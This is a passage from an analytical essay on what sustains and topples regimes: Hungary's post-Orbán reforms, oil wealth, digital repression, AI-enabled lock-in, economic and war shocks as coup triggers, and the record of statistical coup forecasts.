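- barred anyone from serving more than twelve years in parliament, starting with the next election.

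The government also replaced the public broadcaster's managers, took its news off the air for several days, and set up an office to recover public assets that Fidesz's allies had acquired.

Some of these steps resemble the practices they are meant to undo. Before the vote, Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary* (2026) that the government was rushing the changes and removing office holders without due process. The limit on members of parliament would stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 from standing again, according to bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era*. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American conservative think tank, argues that the package makes it harder for future governments to resist the European Union. Supporters reply that officials chosen by Fidesz could otherwise have paralysed the government. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President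 Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* argues that a government would fail if it ignored the old guard's determination to block the transition.

Both sides have a point, because Magyar dismantled Orbán's system in three months with the same power that Orbán had used to build it. If Tisza kept its majority for a decade, little in the constitution would stop it from building a similar system. Its choice of president is one early sign of restraint. András Baka, who succeeded Sulyok, is a former head of the Supreme Court whose term Orbán's government had cut short, and he has no known political ambitions. By November, Pester Lloyd's *Haushalt im Stresstest* (2026) reported that the president had stopped the government's law on assets, so the office still acts as a check. The government also plans a new constitution, and ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* reports that Magyar expects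 to put it to a referendum.

Orbán's defeat is evidence that rulers who keep holding elections can lose them even after sixteen years of changing the rules in their favor. It is weaker evidence about rulers who could ignore the result. To stay in office, Orbán would have needed officials to falsify the count, or police and soldiers to enforce his refusal to leave. A ruler with an automated police force and army would need far fewer people.

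### Rulers who needed fewer people

Some past rulers depended less than others on taxpayers, soldiers or public consent. Oil income, which lets a government pay its security forces without taxing its citizens, is the best-studied source of this independence. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil let governments keep taxes low, spend more on patronage and build up their security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic governments.

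Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed 168 countries from 1800 to 2006 and asked whether each became less democratic as its own resource income rose. They found no such effect over the long run, and some tests showed the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s. When they looked separately at the years since then, they found that oil did harm democracy.

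Wright, Frantz and Geddes partly reconcile these findings in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015). They used the dataset of 280 regimes to compare each country with itself over time, and found that more oil wealth helped a regime survive by protecting it from rival autocrats. It did not clearly reduce the chance of a transition to democracy. Oil wealth was also associated with higher military spending, which probably discouraged coups. Haber and Menaldo's measure of democracy would miss oil's effect on regime survival, because a country's score changes little when one dictatorship replaces another.

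A ruler can buy loyalty with oil money but still depends on the people who produce the oil. Iran's oil workers went on strike in late 1978 and cut output by more than half, and the shah fled in January 1979. AI might leave a ruler less dependent on workers than oil does, if it could do their jobs as well as bring in the money to pay the guards.

Mass armies may have forced rulers to share power. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) measured the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It found that armies grew in the nineteenth century mainly because railways could move and supply them, and shrank in the late twentieth as precise long-range weapons made large armies less useful. It did not test how these changes affected democracy. Other scholars argue that governments that needed millions of soldiers gave them the vote in return.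 Britain, for example, extended the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918.

By that argument, machines that replace soldiers would remove one reason rulers have shared power. But the historical link between mass armies and democracy is loose. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war, and the Soviet Union conscripted millions without allowing free elections. Democracy also spread in the 1990s while armies were shrinking, so citizens kept the vote for at least a generation after governments stopped needing them as soldiers.

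Foreign protectors have let rulers survive without much support at home. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956, but in 1989 Moscow stopped defending its allies, and communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months. Geddes and colleagues find that only five of the sixteen communist countries that existed in 1988 kept their old regimes. The survivors, including China, Vietnam and Cuba, did not rely on Soviet soldiers to stay in power.

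Oil money and French support helped Omar Bongo and then his son Ali rule Gabon for 56 years, from 1967 to 2023. French paratroopers had reversed a coup there in 1964, and France kept a garrison in the country throughout the Bongos' rule. But the family still needed guards who would obey, and in 2023 the commander of Ali's presidential guard overthrew him while the French troops stayed in their barracks. A ruler whose military AI came from a foreign company or government could also lose that foreign support.

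### Digital repression

Digital tools already let governments watch and censor people with fewer staff. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in six countries, including a policing platform in Xinjiang, Russia's Sfera and a Dutch system. They found similar enabling features in democracies and autocracies, such as central databases that security agencies can search and human reviewers who fail to check the system's output. Their evidence doesn't show whether these systems help governments stay in power.

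Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright tested that more directly in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), using V-Dem's ratings of practices such as online censorship and surveillance. Autocracies that used more digital repression faced less protest afterwards. They also tortured and killed more opponents, so digital repression had not replaced violence. Their essay *The Digital Dictators* (2020) reports that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly twenty-five years since.

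Digital repression probably explains only part of that increase. Short-lived military regimes became much rarer after the Cold War, which raises the average lifespan of the remaining regimes even if none of them becomes more secure. Strong states are also better able to buy surveillance systems, and would have survived more often than weak ones even without them.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, addresses some of these problems by comparing places within one country. It combines Chinese procurement contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and unrest then fell. Because protests often die down by themselves, the paper also uses the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police have already bought. Weather that normally brings more unrest had a smaller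 effect where the police had already bought more AI. This is good evidence that surveillance reduces local protest, but protest removed few of the dictators in Svolik's data, and street cameras do little to reveal a plot among generals.

### The claim that a regime could last forever

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that advanced AI could let a regime last for millions of years if nothing outside it intervened. AI systems could store a ruler's goals exactly, check copies of themselves for errors and enforce the goals without human help, and they would not age or drift from those goals. Bryan Caplan made an earlier version of the argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thought totalitarian states had softened mainly because new leaders lost faith in the system and because freer countries nearby set an example. In his view, a world government with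 better surveillance and longer-lived rulers would have neither weakness. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

No past regime is known to have lasted indefinitely. Even the Venetian republic, which lasted about eleven centuries, fell to Napoleon in 1797. This is strong evidence about regimes run by people, but a regime run by machines could fail for different reasons. Caplan's point about successors is also weaker in the short run than it looks. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases since 1946 in which a dictator died in office. Having a ruler who never died would therefore do more to prevent slow change than to prevent collapse.

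A regime with any fixed yearly risk of ending will eventually end. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its risk would have to be 0.07% a year, about a thirtieth of the risk for monarchies. To have a chance of lasting forever, its risk would have to keep falling. For example, if the risk started at 5% a year and halved every decade, the regime would have a 47% chance of never ending. AI could therefore let a regime rule indefinitely only if it kept making the regime more secure, including against dangers that did not exist when the regime took power.

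Loyal machines might protect a ruler from his own insiders, and surveillance might protect him from protesters, but neither would remove the threat from other countries. Svolik's 16 removals by foreign powers, over some 4,500 country-years of autocracy, come to about 0.36% a year. At that rate, a ruler whom only foreigners could remove would have an even chance of lasting about 200 years and a 3% chance of lasting a thousand. The rate could be much higher if rival states saw an AI-run dictatorship as a threat, or much lower if its weapons were so superior that no state dared attack.

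## Wars, economic crises and new technology as triggers

A yearly rate of coups or democratic breakdowns is an average over calm and troubled years. A forecaster who expects a troubled decade needs to know how much the risk rises in a troubled year.

Suppose that 5% of years are crisis years, and that the risk of a coup in them is five times the normal risk, r. The average risk is then

0.95 × r + 0.05 × 5r = 1.2r.

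Because crises are rare, they raise the long-run average annual risk by only a fifth. If that average is 0.3%, a cautious figure for an old, rich democracy, the risk is 0.25% in a normal year and 1.25% in a crisis year.

| Ten-year period | Chance of at least one coup |
|---|---|
| Ten normal years | 2.5% |
| Ten years at the average rate | 3.0% |
| Ten crisis years in a row | 11.8% |

Multiplying the average of 0.3% by five gives 1.5%, which is too high because the average already includes some crisis years. The correct multiplier is 5/1.2, or about 4.2.

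The fivefold increase is invented. Most estimates for real shocks range from no increase to a threefold increase, and the larger estimates come from poor or young democracies.

### Growth and coups

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a bad economy brings on coups. According to a review in an early draft of Krishnarajan's *Economic Growth and Coup Attempts*, studies from the 1960s to the 1980s generally found that it does, but most newer ones, including Powell's and Singh's, found no clear effect.

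Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, argued that bad data had hidden the effect of growth on coups. Growth figures for poor countries are so unreliable that the yearly rates in four standard datasets correlate with one another at only 0.49 to 0.78. Kim therefore used an instrumental variable design. He isolated the part of each country's growth explained by rainfall and temperature, which plotters can't control, and tested whether it predicted coup attempts.

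The results, which Kim summarised for Good Authority, depend heavily on the method. In the ordinary analysis, a fall in growth of 6 to 8 percentage points raised the yearly chance of a coup attempt by 0.08 to 0.6 points. In the analysis using weather, the same fall raised it by 9 to 11 points, which would roughly triple the risk, since attempts occurred in about 5% of country-years between 1950 and 2010.

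Measurement error can't easily explain why the weather estimate is at least fifteen times larger than the ordinary one. If the four datasets' errors were independent, their correlations of 0.49 to 0.78 would mean that measurement error had at most halved the ordinary estimate. The datasets probably share some errors, though, so measurement error could have reduced it by more than half. Weather might also affect coups in ways other than through growth, such as by raising food prices, which would inflate the weather estimate.

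A similar study of civil war is a reason for caution about these results. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999 and found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the next year by half. In 2011 Antonio Ciccone showed that the result came from unusually high rainfall two years before a conflict, not from droughts, and that it disappeared in newer data.

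Kim's explanation of which economic shocks matter is more useful for forecasting than his exact numbers. He argues that a temporary slump gives plotters a reason to act because it weakens the government without making power less valuable to hold. A lasting slump also reduces the value of holding power. Kim used oil prices to measure lasting shocks and found that they had little effect on coups.

Shocks may also raise the risk of a coup mainly by reducing the government's ability to pay its soldiers. The students at LSE found that growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own, and suggested that falling revenue and military pay are better warning signs. This fits Powell's finding that well-funded armies attempt fewer coups. In the students' models, a coup in the past five years adds about 10 points to a country's predicted risk, as much as Kim's large growth shock.

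Krishnarajan proposes that economic growth had little effect on whether governments survived during the Cold War, when a superpower could keep an unsuccessful one in office, but has mattered more since. The draft took about three weeks, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it is right, rates from before 1990 understate how sensitive governments are to recessions now.

### Banking crashes and extremist votes

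Rich democracies have had too few coups for this kind of study, so researchers have looked at elections instead. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. It follows each country for the years after a recession began and compares recessions with a banking crisis to those without one.

*The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) finds that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% in the five years after a banking crisis, so a party on 10% would rise to 13%. Far-left parties did not gain as much. Street protests more than doubled. Most effects faded within ten years. Ordinary recessions and severe slumps without a crash had little or no effect. The paper suggests that voters blame banking crises on policy failures and resent bailouts.

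The result depends partly on how the researchers classified parties. They put Italy's Five Star Movement on the far left, for example, although many observers would call it neither left nor right. Reclassifying one large party could change the gap between the far left and far right after 2008, but it probably wouldn't change the far right's gains, which also appear between the wars.

None of these outcomes is a democratic breakdown. Greece's 1967 coup, the clearest breakdown since 1950 among the 20 countries, did not follow a banking crash. A larger far-right vote could make a later takeover by an elected leader more likely, but the study does not measure that effect.

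### The interwar breakdowns

The years between the world wars combined nearly every kind of strain on democracies. Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017), in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, identified 44 periods of democracy between 1918 and 1939, using a loose definition that requires only competitive elections. Of these, 27 ended in breakdown and 17 lasted until 1939. Among the countries of Europe and the former British settler colonies, democracy survived far more often in those that had been democratic for at least ten years before the First World War.

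| Democratic for ten years before the war? | Survived | Broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, such as Britain, Denmark and the United States | 12 | 0 |
| No, such as Germany, Italy and Poland | 3 | 12 |

The three newer democracies that survived were Sweden, Finland and Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia lasted only until 1938.

By Cornell and colleagues' dates, the newer democracies had 14 breakdowns in about 160 country-years, or about 9% a year, counting two each for Bulgaria and Romania. Przeworski and Limongi found a rate of 5.7% a year between 1950 and 1990 for democracies with incomes of $1,001 to $2,000. Many of the interwar democracies were also poor, so the Depression and its aftermath may have raised their risk by only about half.

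The older democracies had no breakdowns in about 250 country-years, which is consistent with any yearly rate up to about 1.2%. Their survival does not show that they were immune, because their risk could have been as high as four times the 0.3% average.

Cornell and colleagues attribute the pattern to habits and organisations that the older democracies had built before the crises began. In Denmark, three of the four main parties agreed on a large economic package on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor of Germany. In Belgium, the established parties and the Communists backed Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland against the leader of the fascist-inspired Rexists in a 1937 by-election, and the Rexists declined after their leader lost. *Democratic Legacies, the Associational Landscape, and Democratic Survival* reports that strong networks of clubs, unions and other associations also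 correlated with democratic survival after controlling for other factors.

Germany, Austria and Italy had such networks too, but their democracies still broke down. Cornell and colleagues point out that all three were new democracies with powerful landowners and bitter grievances over the peace settlement. Explaining the exceptions with additional causes makes the theory harder to test. The older democracies were also wealthy, and most were in the same region, so the twelve survivors provide fewer than twelve independent tests.

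*Economic Crisis and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Years* (2015), an earlier paper that shares two authors with that study, found a larger role for the economy. Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning used a survival model, which estimates how a country's risk of breakdown changes from year to year, on 37 democratic periods and 18 breakdowns. Each one-point fall in average growth over the previous three years raised the risk of breakdown by 11.6%, with a margin of error from 3.0% to 20.9%. Growth in the previous year alone made no difference. They think opponents of democracy need several bad years to organise.

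The effect compounds, so if growth averages ten points lower for three years, roughly as it did in the United States after 1929, the risk is about three times as high (1.116^10). According to the 2017 article, however, economic crisis in itself was not an important cause. The two analyses cover different sets of countries, but both agree that crises mainly endangered fragile democracies. A forecaster could reasonably use a threefold increase for a new democracy in a deep depression, but should be much less sure that it applies to an old one.

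Even the threefold estimate may partly reflect politics abroad, since most breakdowns after the crash followed Hitler's takeover. Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup argue in *International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe* that the rise of autocratic great powers set an example that polarized smaller countries where democracy was already weak. Breakdowns that encourage one another are not independent, so the true margin of error is wider than the published one.

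### Defeat and emergency powers

In *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson (1995) studied wars from 1816 to 1975 and found that leaders who took their countries to war risked losing office, especially if they lost the war or casualties were high. Long experience in office protected autocrats more than democrats. Democratic leaders also chose wars they were less likely to lose, which leaves few democratic defeats to study.

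Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who helped compile the Archigos dataset on leaders, found that defeat in war shortened autocrats' rule more than democrats'. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), they argue that leaders who fear a coup or revolt may start a war to stay in power, while leaders who risk only an election defeat have little to gain from war. Some leaders who fall after a war were therefore already in danger before it. *War outcomes and leader tenure* argues that earlier studies neglected whether people blame the leader for entering the war.

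A leader's fall is not the same as a democratic breakdown, and military defeat has often ended dictatorships. Argentina's junta lost the Falklands War in 1982 and held free elections the next year. But defeat has also ended an old democracy. On 10 July 1940, with German troops occupying much of France, the French parliament voted by 569 to 80 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers to write a new constitution. The count by Cornell and colleagues stops in 1939, so it lists France among its twelve surviving democracies. Extending the count by a year to include this breakdown would raise the older democracies' rate from zero to about 0.4% a year, though few people would expect the vote to have happened without the invasion.

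War and disorder also give governments a legal reason to suspend normal limits on their power. In 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg began appointing German chancellors who had no parliamentary majority and governed largely by emergency decree. Hitler used the fire that destroyed the parliament building in February 1933 to suspend civil liberties. After the failed coup of 2016, Erdoğan ruled Turkey under a state of emergency for two years, during which he held the referendum that expanded his powers.

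Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. Part of that increase must come from the crisis behind the emergency, and part from leaders who declared one because they already planned to weaken their opponents. Emergency powers are most dangerous when the leader who holds them also decides when they end. Britain postponed a general election because of the Second World War, but held it in 1945, when voters removed Winston Churchill.

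### Radio, phones and robots

New technology can change what people believe and whom they vote for, and several studies measure this well. Maja Adena and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. After the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news in 1929, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where more people could listen, though the effect was too small to save the republic. Hitler took control of the radio in January 1933, and by the March election it was winning votes for the Nazis instead.

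Mobile internet has mostly made governments less popular. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of mobile coverage from 2008 to 2017. Approval of the government fell as coverage spread, but only where the internet was uncensored, and it fell most where the traditional press was censored. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them. The fall in approval can be good for democracy, since it came partly from people learning about real corruption. It also explains why autocrats invest in online censorship.

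Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that industrial robots moved votes to the right in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs each voter would probably have held before robots arrived, and how easily machines could do those jobs, because automation may already have pushed people out of their old work. Voters more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for cultural attitudes.

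Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in parts of the United States with more robots. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if there had been slightly fewer robots. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so almost anything that helped him a little could have decided them.

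These designs are good at measuring a technology's effect on opinion because signals, phones and robots reached some regions before others. They can't measure its effect on regime survival, because all the regions of a country share one government. In 1933, German areas with strong and weak radio signals came under the same dictatorship. Researchers would have to compare whole countries instead, but countries adopt most new technologies at about the same time and differ in many other ways.

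### Whether an AI transition resembles these shocks

The robot studies would be the closest precedent for AI replacing workers quickly, but they measure much smaller changes. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers, about the increase in the United States between 1993 and 2007, cut the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That would be a rise of at least six points, about thirty times the effect of the robots. Multiplying the effect on votes by thirty would be a guess, because governments might compensate people who lost their jobs, or a large enough shock might set off unrest that smaller ones don't.

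The growth studies are a poor guide to AI, which might raise output while destroying jobs. A forecaster who looked only at growth would then lower their estimate of coup risk. By Kim's reasoning, though, plotters should be more willing to act if rulers stand to gain lastingly more from controlling the state. The research on banking crises would apply more directly if investors lost heavily on AI companies and banks failed as a result.

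All of these shocks change how many people want to remove a government or will tolerate its abuses. No depression or military defeat has reduced the number of people a plotter needs, as an army of obedient machines would. A multiplier on coup risk estimated from these shocks therefore leaves out the main mechanism that worries Forethought.

An AI transition could also bring several shocks at once, as happened in Europe in the early 2010s, when banks were failing, mobile internet was spreading and factories were adding robots. Studies of one shock may attribute the others' effects to it. Forecasters must also decide how to combine the estimates. Suppose a depression triples the risk of breakdown and a state of emergency raises it by 75%. A normal yearly risk of 0.25% then becomes 1.3% if the effects multiply, or 0.9% if they add. Too few democracies have gone through both at once for researchers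 to say which is closer. The 75% figure is also for democratic decline, which often stops short of breakdown.

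## How well coups and irregular changes of leader have been forecast

Researchers can estimate only roughly how much a recession or a war raises the risk of a coup. Forecasters have still tried to estimate every country's risk by combining such shocks with slower-changing conditions, such as poverty and type of government. Most coups occur in the fifth of countries that the better models rank as riskiest, but in a typical year more than nine in ten of those countries have no coup.

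### The main systems

For decades after 1945, governments relied on country experts to judge which states might collapse. The experts' failure to predict major events led to the development of statistical models, according to USIP, an institute funded by the US Congress. The best known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) uses only four inputs: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries have internal wars, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. The odds of instability were 37 times as high in partial democracies split into uncompromising factions as in full autocracies.

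The Task Force's model gives two-year forecasts of civil wars, genocides and sudden losses of democracy or state authority. It therefore covers coups against democracies, but usually not coups that replace one dictator with another. Each year from 2012 to 2015, Jay Ulfelder, a former research director of the Task Force, published an estimate of each country's risk of a coup attempt.

Michael Ward and Andreas Beger forecast irregular leadership changes, in which a coup, rebellion or protest removes a leader in violation of the country's rules. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger 2017) describes the six-month forecasts they began producing for the Task Force in 2014 and issued monthly during 2015. They combined seven models, each of which treats some countries as having no risk and estimates how long the others will go before an irregular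 change.

Beger and Ward also made forecasts for coups alone on their site, Predictive Heuristics. *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) describes two methods that choose among many possible inputs. Lasso regression drops inputs that add little, and a random forest averages many decision trees. The inputs include past coups, the leader's years in office, and phone and internet use. Beger and Ward reasoned, much as Singh does, that plotters find it harder to convince everyone they have won when people can communicate freely. They left out military spending and rival security forces, which Powell found to matter, because those data have too many gaps.

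CoupCast estimated each national leader's coup risk every month. Curtis Bell created it at One Earth Future, an American nonprofit, along with REIGN, a dataset of more than 130,000 monthly records on leaders and elections. *Predicting Regime Change* reports that One Earth Future gave up CoupCast in 2021, partly because its director had come to doubt that the forecasts could affect policy. The University of Central Florida took it over, and Jonathan Powell now directs it from the University of Kentucky. In January 2026, CoupCast's page still announced a relaunch for spring 2025. Beger and Ward had used REIGN in their own models, so ending one small project can deprive other forecasters of data.

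V-Dem forecasts adverse regime transitions, meaning a drop from one of its four types of government to a lower one within two years. Its method averages forecasts from three machine-learning models, uses more than 400 inputs and covers 169 countries, according to *Varieties of Forecasts*.

| System | Event | Time ahead | Public forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force model | Civil war, genocide, loss of democracy or state authority | Two years | Published test covers 1995–2004 |
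| Ulfelder | Coup attempt | One year | 2012–2015 |
| Ward and Beger | Irregular leadership change | Six months | From 2014, monthly in 2015 |
| Predictive Heuristics | Coup attempt | One year | Editions include 2017 and 2020 |
| CoupCast | Coup | One month | REIGN files end in August 2021 |
| V-Dem | Drop in type of government | Two years | Page still showed 2022–2023 in May 2026 |

### Why most alarms are false

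Suppose that coups occur in 1% of country-years, and that a model flags 80% of the years with a coup and 10% of the years without one. Out of 1,000 country-years, it produces these results:

| | Coup | No coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |

Only 8 of the 107 flagged country-years, or 7.5%, have a coup. The flag is still useful, since it raises the estimated risk from 1% to 7.5%, but the other 99 alarms are false. The model wrongly flags only a small share of quiet years, but these errors add up because there are 99 quiet years for every year with a coup.

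Recall is the share of coups that a model catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that prove correct, here 7.5%. Precision depends on the base rate. If coups occurred in 5% of country-years, about the average for attempts between 1950 and 2010, the same model would have a precision of 30%. As coups become rarer, a model that is just as good at distinguishing countries that will have coups from those that won't raises more false alarms for every coup it catches.

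Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a model. The model above is right in 90% of cases, but a forecaster who never predicts a coup is right in 99%. Ulfelder wrote of his own forecasts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Predicting the coups of 2014* that the safest bet for almost any country in any year is that no coup attempt will occur.

Every result also depends on where the forecaster sets the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold catches more coups but raises more false alarms, and the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as the students at LSE point out. Researchers therefore often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC), which summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen coup year a higher risk than a randomly chosen quiet year, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.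 Because it compares one coup year with one quiet year at a time, it does not depend on how rare coups are. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) does depend on this. Guessing scores the base rate on that measure, so a score of 0.05 can be good when coups are rare.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. In the example, a forecaster who always says 1% scores 0.0099, and one who says 7.5% for flagged countries and 0.2% for the rest scores 0.0094. The improvement is only 5%, although the second forecaster knows far more about where coups will happen.

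### Results in years the models had not seen

Goldstone and colleagues reported that their model correctly classified over 80% of cases. Their sample had three stable cases for every onset of instability, whereas worldwide an onset occurred in about 2% of country-years. Among the tenth of the sample with the highest estimated risk, 87% had an onset two years later, but this figure is not an estimate of the risk facing a real country, because onsets were much more common in the sample than in the world.

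They also ran a more realistic test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model using only earlier data and ranked every eligible country by risk. The riskiest fifth included 18 of the 21 onsets but also 233 country-years with no onset, so 7% of the country-years in that group had an onset. In the riskiest tenth, 14 of about 125 country-years had an onset, or 11%. The invented example gives almost exactly the same figures.

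This test was not fully out-of-sample, because the researchers had chosen the four inputs using data that ran to 2003. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the test period, and was relatively poor afterwards. They showed that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Choosing the inputs using data from the test years would also make those years look unusually predictable. Either way, forecasters should expect the model to perform less well today than its published results suggest.

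The coup models have a similar record. Predictive Heuristics tested its 2020 edition on the years 2010 to 2019.

| Outcome | Cases | Base rate | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any coup attempt | 18 | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.047 |
| Successful coup | 10 | 0.7% | 0.78 | 0.043 |
| Failed attempt | 9 | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.021 |

The model would rank a year with an attempt above a year without one about four times in five. Its AUC-PR of 0.047 is nearly four times what guessing would score, but average precision was still under 5%. The 2017 edition, tested on 2007 to 2016, scored almost the same, with an AUC-ROC of 0.81 and an AUC-PR of 0.052. Beger and Ward remark that forecasts of many kinds of conflict seem to level off at an AUC-ROC of about 0.8. With 18 attempts in the test, a few unexpected ones could change any of these figures.

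The models' data also leave out many of the most useful cases. About 30% of the coup attempts since 1960 are missing from the 2017 edition, mostly because the countries had no income figures for those years. Many of the missing records come from newly independent states of the 1960s and 1970s, where coups were especially likely.

### Knowing where but not when

Goldstone and colleagues' model correctly classified 75% of cases with four years' notice, about 80% with two, and only slightly more with one. A model that detected approaching trouble should improve much more as the event gets closer. Most of this model's inputs change slowly, so it identifies fragile countries but gives little indication of which year instability will begin.

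Their estimates of waiting times fit this reading. Almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. A constant risk of 11% a year, the rate in the realistic test, would give 44% and 69%, so the annual risk stays about the same after a country enters the top group.

Forecasts for short periods stay low even for the riskiest countries. The highest probability in Ward and Beger's forecast for the first half of 2015 was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso, according to Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015). Officers seized power there for about a week in September, eleven weeks after the forecast period ended. Yemen was not among the four countries with the highest risks, but its president resigned under pressure from Houthi rebels in January 2015. He later withdrew his resignation, so it is debatable whether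 the forecast missed anything.

The model did better on Thailand's coup in May 2014. It had put the risk of an irregular leadership change there at 9% over six months, among the 20 highest in the world. In Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), Beger called this 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month forecast with a monthly rate of 0.17%. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so Thailand's risk was about nine times the average. The forecast also implied a 91% chance of no change, but Beger argued that with events this rare, the ranking is more informative than the probabilities.

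### Forecasts of recent coups

CoupCast rated the risk high in Chad and Mali in 2021, and both countries lost their leaders that year. But Mali had already had a coup nine months earlier, which makes any model's estimate high, and the change in Chad began when rebels killed the president. Successes like these are weak evidence of accuracy unless we also know how many countries had equally high warnings but no irregular change of leader. In May 2022 Mali's junta said it had foiled another coup. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, noted that CoupCast showed a significant risk for that month, but observers doubted there had been a plot, so it is unclear whether the warning was right.

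By the time soldiers overthrew the governments of Niger and Gabon in 2023, Ulfelder had stopped publishing forecasts and CoupCast's estimates in the REIGN files had ended. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* did cover 2022 and 2023, but it estimates the risk of any move to a less democratic type of government over two years. That includes coups that end multiparty elections, but even a high score would have been little help in predicting a coup in a particular month.

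Flagging every country with a coup attempt in the previous five years would have worked well in 2023. This rule would have picked out both Niger, where an attempt failed in March 2021, and Gabon, where one failed in January 2019. The students at LSE also found a recent coup to be one of the strongest predictors. The rule would have had mixed results in 2025, flagging Guinea-Bissau, where there had been an attempt in 2022, but not Madagascar, where the last one was in 2010, or Benin.

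The students' own models rated Burkina Faso as high-risk before its 2022 coups, because nine of the ten most similar past cases had led to coups. The models missed the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil in 2023. For Haiti in 2024, the students call a probability of about 0.3 low, although it is many times the base rate. They argue that the better warning was that Haiti's risk had risen 1.57 standard deviations above its own average. If risk scores followed a bell curve, about 6% of country-years would rise at least that far, or nine of 150 countries in an average year. Gangs outside the state did much to force out Haiti's prime minister that year, so Powell and Thyne's definition may not count his removal as a coup. These examples come from the period the students used to build and test the models, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts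 published in advance.

### Human forecasters

People on public forecasting sites usually start from a base rate and adjust it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a coup would succeed in Africa within six months and scored the answers in eight periods, the first ending in October 2024. It received 838 forecasts from 95 people. Many started from the Poisson calculation, and one raised the long-run rate slightly because French and European troops had left the region.

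| Forecasts made | Final crowd forecast | Coup within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 53% | No |
| October | 51% | No |
| November | 54% | No |
| December | 49% | No |
| January 2025 | 43% | No |
| February | 45% | No |
| March | 41% | No |
| April to 12 October | 28% | Yes |

The crowd's forecasts fell as the quiet months passed and were lowest just before the coup in Madagascar, even though youth protests had been going on there for more than two weeks. These eight forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.27. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A constant 55%, the Poisson figure based on coups since 1960, would have scored 0.29, and a constant 29%, the frequency in the 2010s, would have scored 0.14.

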